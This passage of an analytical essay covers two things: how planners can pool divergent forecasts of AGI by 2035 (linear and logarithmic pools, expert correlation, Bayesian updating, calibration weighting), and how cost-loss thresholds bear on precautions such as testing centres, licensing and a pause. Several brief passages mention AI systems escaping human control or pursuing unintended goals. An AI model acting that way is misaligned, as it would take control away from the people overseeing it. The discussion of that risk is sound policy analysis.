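
The panel's later dates imply that the yearly chance rises, which would make the figure for 2035 a little lower. But the panel's definition leaves out systems that companies keep to themselves, and counting them would raise the figure. The panel also includes some industry leaders, so it isn't a pure sample of researchers. Planners have to make adjustments like these by hand, and they should write down each one so that others can dispute it.

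Of the two insiders who debated the question in November 2026, one put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and the other put it at about 20%. Extended to 2035, one forecast would probably be above 60% and the other below.

### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With w as the weight on researchers, p the researchers' probability and q the insiders',

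P = w·p + (1 − w)·q.

Equal weights give 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w·ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − w)·ln(q / (1 − q)).

With equal weights, this means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The researchers' odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and the insiders' are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The square root of their product is 0.514, which corresponds to a probability of 0.514/1.514, or about 34%.

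Log-odds are a natural unit because evidence of a given strength shifts them by the same amount whatever probability a person starts with. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, explains that the logarithmic pool gives the view of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's.

In the example, the choice of formula matters far less than the choice of weights:

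| Weight on insiders | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 23% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 34% |
| 75% | 49% | 47% |

The two formulas diverge when someone is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The logarithmic pool is about 3%, while the linear pool is 25%. If the researchers in the example had said 1% instead of 15%, the linear pool would fall only to 30.5%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 11%.

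Whether a near-zero probability deserves that much influence depends on how the person arrived at it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw anything. Each therefore gives almost no chance to the bed they checked and about 50% to each of the others. The linear pool gives the third bed 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible because each expert had looked under a bed and ruled it out.

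Few people who give AGI a 1% chance have evidence that conclusive, since nobody has derived a limit that covers all current methods. The logarithmic pool can also be fragile. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the AI Impacts survey data because, for nearly every year, many of the curves fitted to respondents' answers were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single zero forces the whole pool to zero. Capping the extreme answers first avoids this problem, but the cap then largely determines the result. On these data, the ordinary average roughly matched the logarithmic pool with answers capped at about 10% and 90%.

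A safety planner has a further reason to prefer the linear pool. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this winter and another gives it one in a million. The linear pool is 5%, and the logarithmic pool is about one in 3,000. If the town below can't tell which engineer is right, it should act on something like the 5%, because there is a real chance that the worried engineer is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average in a similar case, with experts at 1% and 10% and no way to tell which to trust. The dispute over scaling looks much the same, because the insiders' extrapolation is either broadly sound or not, and the truth is unlikely to be a compromise between the two views.

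The logarithmic pool also depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Say researchers give 5% to the years up to 2030 and 10% to 2031–2035, while insiders give 40% and 20%. If the planner pools those two periods and "later" separately and then adds the first two, the chance by 2035 is 33%, compared with 34% if everything up to 2035 is pooled as one period. The gap is small here, but two analysts with the same data and weights can publish different numbers. The linear pool gives 37.5% however the planner divides the years.

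Planners don't have to merge the forecasts. *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of the philosophical literature by Elkin and Pettigrew, describes methods that keep a range, which here would be 15% to 60%. If a precaution would be justified at 15%, planners can take it without settling how to weight the forecasts. The range is less useful when a decision would be right at 50% but wrong at 20%, because planners then have to settle the weights.

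### How many opinions 475 people amount to

Weighting each group by its size would give the survey too much weight, because 475 researchers who have read the same papers, tried the same public models and argued at the same conferences will tend to make the same mistakes. The large sample makes the survey a good measure of what researchers think, but adds much less to the evidence that they are right.

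Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much less. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same one. Then n experts are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. With n = 475 and r = 0.3, that is 475/143.2, or about 3.3.

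The same correction applies to insiders. The 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered the company's poll share an employer, internal results and often a view of the future that led them to apply.

| Correlation r | 475 researchers | 1,334 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Unless the correlation r is tiny, the number of people hardly matters, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/r. Perhaps only about 260 of the 475 respondents to the AAAI survey answered the AGI question, but with r = 0.3, either number is equivalent to about 3.3 independent people.

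Nobody has measured r for either group, but *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine estimated how many advertising pages it would sell, the average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The Time figure is higher than the r the formula needs, because people also agree when their estimates are accurate. Even so, 0.3 doesn't look too high for AI researchers.

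Insiders' forecasts may well be more correlated than academics', since a company's staff see the same unreleased models and talk every day. If r were 0.2 for the academics and 0.5 for the insiders, the groups would be worth about 5 and 2 independent opinions. Weighting them 5 to 2 lowers the linear pool from 37.5%, its value with equal weights, to 28%. But this assumes that an independent insider knows no more than an independent academic. If private information makes the insider's opinion worth two and a half times as much, the groups get equal weight again.

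The formula also suggests an easy way to improve the forecast. Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's earlier finding that adding a person who thinks differently from the rest can help more than adding the person with the best individual record. Ten forecasts from chip engineers, economists, former employees and people who study past technologies would probably add more than another thousand answers from a scientific society.

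### What a sceptical majority is worth as evidence

The AAAI result isn't itself a forecast for 2035, but a planner can use it as evidence on whether current methods will stall. What matters is how much more often majorities say "not enough" about methods that fail than about methods that succeed. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

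Suppose majorities say "not enough" for 80% of methods that later fail and 50% of those that later succeed. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A planner who started with a 50% probability that current methods will fall short, or odds of 1, ends with odds of 1.6. The new probability is 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

The 80% and 50% are assumptions, so it helps to vary them:

| Says "not enough" if the method fails / succeeds | Likelihood ratio | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% |
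|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | 1.14 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 80% / 50% | 1.6 | 41% | 62% | 79% |
| 90% / 30% | 3 | 56% | 75% | 88% |

The second percentage in each pair is the more disputable. If many researchers in a field favour rival methods, they might say "not enough" almost regardless of the truth, and their verdict would then carry little information. This is the main reason to doubt a ratio as high as 3 for the AAAI survey, since many AAAI members favour symbolic techniques. But anyone who thinks researchers usually recognise a winning method would put the second percentage well below 50%. The famous cases can't settle the disagreement, because people remember them for the experts' mistakes.

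Near-unanimity also helps less than one might expect. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose questions were later resolved, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict the panel's performance.

Treating respondents as independent produces absurd results here. Suppose each one would say "not enough" with probability 0.8 if current methods fail and 0.5 if they succeed. If 361 of 475 said so, which is 76%, and all of them judged independently, the likelihood ratio would be

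1.6³⁶¹ × 0.4¹¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸,

where 0.4 is the corresponding ratio, 0.2/0.5, for those who didn't. No survey could justify that much confidence. If a planner scales the same evidence down to 3.3 people, as a rough correction for r = 0.3, the ratio is again about 1.6.

Past judgements suggested that a claim covering every method in use in early 2025 has a 50% to 80% chance of being right once a majority has made it. That range therefore describes a planner's estimate after applying the likelihood ratio. A planner who starts at 50% and applies a ratio of 1.6 ends at 62%, which is inside the range, while reaching 80% would take a ratio of 4. A planner who starts from a figure in that range and then multiplies the odds by 1.6 has counted the majority's verdict twice.

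The formula for the chance of AGI by 2035 shows how much the survey should change a forecast. The earlier made-up values put that chance at 0.8 if current methods are enough and 0.25 if they aren't. With no survey and an even chance that they are enough, the total is 52.5%. The survey lowers the chance that they are enough to 38%, so the total becomes 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.25, or about 46%. Even a likelihood ratio of 3 would leave it at 39%. A sceptical majority should lower a planner's forecast, but on these assumptions not by enough to make AGI by 2035 a remote possibility.

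### Weights from tested accuracy

Since the weights matter so much, the best way to choose them would be to test the people making the forecasts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this that engineers and public-health agencies use. He describes it in the magazine Resources (2016).

Each expert gives a middle estimate for every unknown quantity, along with a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. About ten of the questions come from the expert's own field and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, about nine of those ten answers should fall between the low and high values. If only two do, the expert is badly overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly by chance only about four times in ten million. Each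 expert's weight depends on both a calibration score and a score for how narrow their ranges are, because very wide ranges can contain the truth without being useful.

*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed the 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than those that gave everyone the same weight.

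Testing experts is a better way to judge their accuracy than relying on their reputation. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions, then answered the questions. Their ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, so they largely agreed on who the experts were. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relation was not statistically significant in any workshop. A planner should therefore be slow to give a forecast extra weight just because a prizewinner or a chief executive made it.

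An AI version of Cooke's test would be cheap to run. It could ask 20 academics and 20 company researchers for ranges on ten quantities that will be known within six months, such as the best score on a new benchmark, a company's revenue, or how often agents fail at a month-long project. The AAAI survey included no such test. Skill at six-month forecasts may not carry over to forecasts for 2035, however. Insiders would probably win a short test because they have already seen the next models, and a planner who then gave them most of the weight on a ten-year question would be rewarding them for knowledge that will be out of date by then. Some of the test questions should therefore be ones where early access helps little, such as how fast hospitals will adopt a tool.

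Planners can also use past forecasts to set the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a rule, due to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, for updating the weights in a linear pool when new evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If researchers had given some event 10%, insiders had given it 30%, and it happened, equal weights would become 25% for researchers and 75% for insiders. In the running example, this would raise the pooled forecast from 37.5% to 49%, even if neither group changed its own forecast.

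This rule is easy to abuse. Benchmark results from the same months are closely linked, so ten results of that kind should count as little more than one. Treating them as independent would favour the insiders by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The rule also has to cover the insiders' failures, so anyone who applies it to mathematics problems should also apply it to predictions about jobs and economic growth.

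Relying on track records carries a subtler danger. Huang's *Track Records* simulated a community of scientists estimating the bias of a coin. Each one tossed the coin and could see how accurate everyone else's past predictions had been. In one version, the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Beliefs ended up less accurate in that version, and standing in the community was a worse guide to who was accurate, because people settled too early on the opinions of a few. A planner can avoid most of this by collecting forecasts before the forecasters have seen one another's, but that is difficult in a field where everyone follows the same few famous forecasters.

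### Pushing the pooled forecast further out

An average of forecasts can be less confident than the combined evidence warrants. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, and each then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, which is correct if they saw the same toss. If they saw different tosses, the combined evidence is two heads, and the correct probability is 3/4.

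Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from the starting point. The move should be larger when the experts' information overlaps less. According to the thesis, Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts in 2014 by doubling the forecast's distance from the starting point in log-odds.

The technique pushes a forecast away from a starting point, which should be the probability that someone with no special information would give. Nobody can agree on that probability, and the result depends on it. People often describe the starting point as 50%, and in the running example, doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds takes the logarithmic pool from 34% down to 21%. If the starting point is 10%, both groups, at 15% and 60%, have moved upwards from it, and the same doubling takes the pool up to 70%.

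So extremizing is of little use here. It works best for questions like those in forecasting tournaments, where many people with different information lean the same way. Researchers and insiders disagree, and members of each group have largely the same information.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods have trouble when most people are wrong and a knowledgeable minority is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to detect such cases. The surveyor asks people for their answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted.

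One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the large city they have heard of. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and also know that most people don't. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. People who know these rates but are unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Because the true answer is no, only 60% do, which makes "no" more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

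The surprisingly popular rule needs respondents' predictions of each other's answers, and there is no sign that the AAAI survey asked for them. The 2022 survey of language researchers did. Only 17% of its respondents thought scaling would be enough, while the respondents' prediction was 47%. The sceptical answer was therefore 30 points more popular than predicted, so the rule clearly favours it.

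That deserves some weight, but not much. The rule can only bring out knowledge that some respondents already have, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, and nobody in 2022 knew what language models would be able to do by 2100. Prelec and colleagues also warn that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

In the Philadelphia case, people mispredict others' answers because they are unsure of the truth, but the language researchers may have mispredicted simply because they heard more from advocates of scaling. About three-quarters of those whom Michael and colleagues surveyed followed or posted about their field on Twitter. If that exposure explains the gap between predicted and actual answers, the gap is not evidence about whether scaling works.

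Another question in the same survey allows a rough check of the rule. More respondents than predicted said that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary, so the rule picks "necessary" there too. Progress since 2022 is evidence against that answer, though it does not refute it, so this check gives little reason to trust the rule on the neighbouring question.

On events that have since happened, the rule's advantage has been small. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried it on American football, basketball and the 2018 US elections:

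| Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly keen followers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule improved forecasts slightly when the participants really were knowledgeable and made them worse when they only said they were. In all three settings, FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecast beat every way of combining the participants' answers. Adding the second question to the next survey of AI researchers would still be worthwhile, because it would take little effort and would show whether they again misjudge one another.

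### Mistakes that outweigh the choice of formula

A planner who collects evidence from the news will see the AAAI result many times. O'Donovan and colleagues, Barfield, and TechSpot all report the 76% figure, but it comes from one set of answers, so the likelihood ratio of 1.6 should be applied only once. That raises a 50% chance of a stall to 62%. Applying it once for each source would multiply the odds by about 4.1 and raise the chance to 80%. The Stanford panel overlaps with the AAAI study, so it shouldn't count as a full separate update either. Similarly, ten articles about one interview with Dario Amodei should count as one insider forecast.

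In one survey, 91% of Anthropic employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In another, 24% of AAAI respondents didn't call it unlikely that scaling would produce AGI. Averaging these figures would not give a 57.5% chance of AGI, because the questions were about different achievements, only one included a date, and both percentages are shares of people, not probabilities.

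Choosing the weights after seeing the result is the hardest mistake to notice. In the running example, a linear pool can produce any number from 15% to 60%. If a programme becomes worthwhile at 30%, an official who would rather not fund it can give insiders slightly less than a third of the weight and cite their shareholdings as the reason. A company that wants the opposite answer can cite the researchers' poor record on benchmarks. Both reasons are true, so an outsider can't tell from them whether someone chose the weights before seeing the result. It helps to write down the weights and the case for them before anyone collects the forecasts, or to have the weights set by someone who doesn't know what depends on the answer.

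## How much to prepare, given the combined probability

The weights matter only if they change what a planner would do. In the running example, researchers give AGI by the end of 2035 a 15% chance and insiders give it 60%. Whether that gap matters for a particular precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss threshold

Weather services have a simple rule for deciding when to prepare. Suppose a council can grit its roads at a cost C, and ice on untreated roads would cost it L. If the chance of ice is p, doing nothing costs p·L on average, so gritting is cheaper whenever p exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, traces the rule back to 1952. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking once the chance passes 10%.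 ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* points out that false alarms and missed events hurt some people more than others, so people who read the same forecast can rightly act differently.

Precautions against AI rarely prevent the whole loss. If one prevents a share e, a planner who takes it pays C and still loses (1 − e)·p·L on average. It is worth taking when

C + (1 − e)·p·L < p·L, or p > C / (e·L).

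The right-hand side is the cost-loss threshold. Here p is the chance that AGI arrives by 2035, and L is the average loss if it arrives without the precaution in place. L is an average because AGI may not cause a disaster. If it has a one-in-ten chance of causing one that costs $20 billion, L is $2 billion.

Suppose a $40 million testing centre would prevent 40% of that $2 billion. (All the costs and losses in these examples are invented.) The threshold is 40/(0.4 × 2,000), or 5%. At the researchers' 15%, the centre prevents an average of $120 million in losses, three times its cost. At the insiders' 60%, it prevents $480 million. Both groups should support building it, so nobody needs to settle the weights first. Even if researchers gave AGI only a 1% chance, the linear pool would stay above 5% as long as insiders had at least 7% of the weight.

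Suppose a restriction on AI development would cost $200 billion in delayed products and prevent half of a $1 trillion loss. Its threshold is 200/(0.5 × 1,000), or 40%. At a probability of 15%, it saves $75 billion on average, for a net loss of $125 billion, while at 60% it saves $300 billion, for a net gain of $100 billion. The linear pool reaches 40% when insiders have about 56% of the weight, so whether the restriction is worth its cost depends on how the groups are weighted.

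The AAAI survey can reverse only a few decisions. In the earlier worked example, it lowered the estimated chance of AGI by 2035 from 52.5% to about 46%, or to 39% if the planner treated it as strong evidence. A measure with a threshold of 5% or 30% is justified at all three probabilities. The $200 billion restriction is justified at 46% but not at 39%, so for that measure it is worth debating how strong the survey is as evidence.

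CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions that the rule works best only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Forecasters can check their calibration for rain, but nobody can do so for AGI. It would therefore be silly to reject the restriction because the pooled probability is 37.5% and the threshold is 40%. Mistakes that close to the threshold are also cheap. At 37.5%, the restriction loses $12.5 billion on average, which is small compared with its $200 billion cost.

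### Precautions that pay off anyway

Some precautions are useful even if AGI doesn't arrive. If b is the benefit in that case, the threshold becomes

p > (C − b) / (e·L − b).

If the testing centre also saves $30 million by finding faults in ordinary AI products, the threshold falls from 5% to 10/770, or 1.3%. If this saving, b, is at least as large as the cost, C, the precaution is worth taking whatever anyone believes about AGI.

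This is why Sarma and colleagues advise prioritizing investments that hold up across scenarios. They want planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

### Lead time

A precaution doesn't help if AGI arrives before it takes effect. The table gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 but after the precaution takes effect, assuming that the chance of AGI is the same in each of the nine years until then.

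| Precaution | Researchers | Equal-weight pool | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at once | 15% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Takes four years, started now | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Takes four years, started in two years | 5% | 11% | 14% |

These are the figures to compare with the threshold. On the pooled forecast, a four-year precaution with a threshold of 15% is worth starting now, but not in two years' time. Waiting may bring a better forecast, but it also uses up much of the benefit. The insiders' figure falls by almost half, so people who expect AGI soon have the most to lose by delaying a slow precaution. (The table stops at 2035, and a precaution that lasts longer is worth more than these numbers imply.)

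For example, Sarma and colleagues think that governments can wait for measurable job losses before paying more to unemployed workers, but that the necessary laws, budgets and retraining places take years to arrange. They also accept that if AGI arrives as soon as some company leaders expect, many preparations won't be ready. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

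### Sorting the measures

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the last column matters most.

| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Easy to undo? | Does the forecast decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low | A year or two | Yes | No |
| Evaluation capacity | Low to moderate | A few years | Yes | No |
| Model security | Moderate to high | Months for basics, years against spies | Mostly | Only how far to go |
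| Emergency powers | Low to draft, high to use | Years to pass, days to use | Often not | For using them, yes |
| Licensing | High | Years | Hard | Yes |
| A pause | Very high | Years to negotiate | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Yes |

Incident reporting rules require companies to notify a public body when an AI system causes harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. They support such rules in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. Its reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also supports incident reporting, along with transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Because both groups support incident reporting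 despite their very different forecasts, a government gains nothing by delaying it until the forecasts agree.

Evaluation capacity is the staff, equipment and access needed to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building this capacity too early is a much smaller mistake than lacking it when it is needed. Even people who doubt the danger can support some preparation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that scenarios in which people lose control of AI are only weakly plausible, yet it still treats further research on them as a safeguard for regulators with small budgets.

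Model security mainly means keeping thieves from copying a model's weights. A company has commercial reasons to stop ordinary criminals, whatever it expects AI to be able to do by 2035. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes much more time and money, and is worth far more if the stolen model could do the work of a whole research institute. The forecast therefore affects how much security a company should aim for, though the long lead time is a reason to start the hard parts early.

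A government with emergency powers could order a company to stop running a model. Drafting such a law takes little effort, and a government that starts only after a disaster will probably write a bad one. Using the law is harder to justify. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. An emergency order to an AI company could do all of these. An expiry date and quick court review would reduce the danger and add little work.

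Licensing would require government approval to build or release powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up with the best closed ones. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open models and then perhaps research. In the formula, e is therefore small and C keeps growing, so the threshold is high. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that testing before release might help in this way.

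The AI Futures Project has proposed the most expensive measure. According to Axios' *First look*, the project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 through an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on the forecast, and also on whether each country could detect cheating by the other.

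But a planner can build the ability to pause without pausing. Methods for verifying a slowdown take years to develop but cost a tiny fraction of what a slowdown would. The signatories of the July 2026 statement asked for tools of this kind. A government can likewise train licensing inspectors and draft licensing rules without bringing them into force. Much of this preparation is justified at a probability of 15%, so planners need the forecast mostly to decide when to use the expensive measures.

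One risk in this approach is that governments tend to use the powers they have. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on AI would stay limited, and they challenge supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. That demand is fair and takes little effort to meet.

### Extra weight for early arrival

If AGI comes in 2029, fewer safeguards will be in place than if it comes in 2040, so an extra dollar or researcher may prevent more harm in the earlier case. That is the main argument for planning as if early arrival were more likely than it is. Participants at an expert meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also noted that forecast timelines had been getting shorter, and took this as a reason for early precautions.

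The argument is sound but incomplete, because the extra effect has to be multiplied by probability. Suppose work aimed at early arrival does 1.5 times as much good if AGI comes early as work aimed at late arrival does if it comes late, but early arrival is only half as likely. The expected value of the early work is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times that of the late work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much good people can do in worlds where AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because very fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of AI taking control by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much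 good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today may well manage that larger cut. Funders probably can't, because it takes time to find good uses for billions of dollars and to train the people who would spend them. The value estimates behind these numbers are very speculative, but the difference between funders and researchers doesn't depend on them much.

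Some of the most useful work also takes a long time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord lists founding a research field, training students and writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world in that time. A five-year project therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk, so it is still the best choice if it was several times better than the alternatives.

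Even forecasters known for predicting early arrival give late arrival a substantial probability. On Ord's reading, Daniel Kokotajlo sees a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly every mental task will arrive during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance that it will arrive during the next, and a 37% chance that it will arrive later. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, whereas people who already work on AI safety may do too much of it and neglect slow projects. The extra weight on early arrival therefore makes most sense for a ministry that has hardly begun to prepare. A foundation that has funded little except urgent work for years may need to shift towards slow projects instead.

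### The case against leaning on asymmetry

The usual argument for preparing is that too little preparation could be catastrophic, while too much only wastes money. RAND's initiative on the politics of AGI starts from this position, and *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, also from RAND, calls the assumption that AGI isn't credible an "unacceptable risk". Rabi made the same point about L when he told Fermi that a ten per cent chance wasn't remote if they might die of it.

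But the argument sets no upper limit on L. As L grows, the threshold, C/(e·L), approaches zero, and almost any precaution passes. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion and a $100 billion programme would prevent a tenth of that loss, the threshold is 0.1%. Including the loss of all future generations can make L larger still. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection, although they favour preparation on the whole.

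A fixed budget helps the planner more than a smaller L does. When several precautions guard against the same loss over the same period, each dollar saves p·L·(e/C) on average. Since p and L are the same for all of them, the ranking depends only on e/C, the share of the loss prevented per dollar. The AAAI survey and the size of the catastrophe affect how large the budget should be, but not which precaution should come first. A planner who has to choose this year between a testing centre and a licensing office could compare them on e/C alone.

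A large L also makes it more important to know whether a precaution works. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 60% chance that licensing would prevent a tenth of the loss, and a 40% chance that it would add a tenth to it by leaving everyone dependent on a few badly protected models. The average e is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or only 0.02. The bigger the catastrophe, the more harm the planner does if a precaution backfires. People who invoke asymmetry usually leave this out, which makes it hard to resist taking a precaution just in case.

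False alarms also damage credibility. Ord worries that many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and that when 2027 passes uneventfully they will dismiss everyone who warns about AI. If F is the cost of lost credibility when AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(e·L + F). With F at $100 million, the threshold for the testing centre (without its side benefit) rises from 5% to 140/900, or 16%, which is just above the researchers' figure. Opening a testing centre quietly would hardly do that much damage, but it might if a minister justified the centre by promising AGI in 2029. It is safer to defend a precaution with a range of dates, or with benefits that don't depend on AGI.

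Precautions can also cause losses that are hard to see. Rules that a large company can afford may ruin a small one, and limits on openly available models may leave power with a few firms. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted, so planners tend to give these losses too little weight next to a vivid disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so the largest loss from keeping the restrictions would have been the businesses that nobody could start.

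These objections are strongest against licensing and a pause, and hardly apply to incident reporting. They are a reason to include the harm in C, or in a negative b, before comparing the threshold with the forecast.

### Resilience instead of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole calculation. They argue that an insurer can estimate a probability from past car accidents, and a poker player from the make-up of the deck, but AI catastrophe has neither similar past cases nor a precise model. They would rather governments built resilience, the capacity to limit damage whatever its source. To guard against biological weapons, this could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. In computer security, it could mean paying people who report flaws and helping hospitals and power companies fix theirs. These measures would also help against attackers who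 have no AI.

They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Similarly, if most services relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. A single leak or cheaper training method could also defeat the restriction.

The AI Futures Project answers the point about probabilities with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the spread of the virus, while others thought that a global disaster required too many unproven assumptions. Governments had to act without a reliable probability. The group argues that people who dismiss a risk as too uncertain are treating deep uncertainty as if it were safety. It admits that one successful alarm doesn't show how often alarms are right, but its argument about uncertainty still holds.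 A government that refuses to fund the testing centre is acting as if p were below 5%, even if it never gives a number.

The doubts about probability therefore matter most for measures with thresholds inside the disputed range. A planner can approve the testing centre as long as they think p is above 5%. The $200 billion restriction requires knowing whether p is above 40%, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can know this with much confidence.

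Resilience works best against people who misuse AI, and less well if the AI systems themselves pursue goals that nobody intended. The AI Futures Project points out that a defender's AI is no protection if it is as untrustworthy as the attacker's. Resilience is also hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has done little of this so far. Restricting five companies is much easier than improving security in thousands of hospitals, so the e of a resilience programme may be lower in practice than on paper.

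One of their recommendations does depend on the forecast. They cautiously favour releasing models openly because it spreads power and helps defenders, though they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An irreversible step needs a wider margin than a reversible one, so openly releasing the most capable models requires a low p and some confidence in that estimate.

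Most of the other resilience measures appeal to people with very different expectations. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their policies may be correct for the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* adds the economic argument that countries good at coping with repeated AI accidents could overtake those that developed the technology first. If so, resilience is useful even without AGI, and its b may be large enough to cover its cost.

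### Expected value and the worst regret

A planner who distrusts all the probabilities can use minimax regret, a rule that needs none. The rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), a paper about weather warnings, gives the regret for a precaution that costs C and prevents the whole of a loss L as C for a false alarm and L − C for a miss. If the precaution prevents only a share e of the loss, the regret for a miss is e·L − C.

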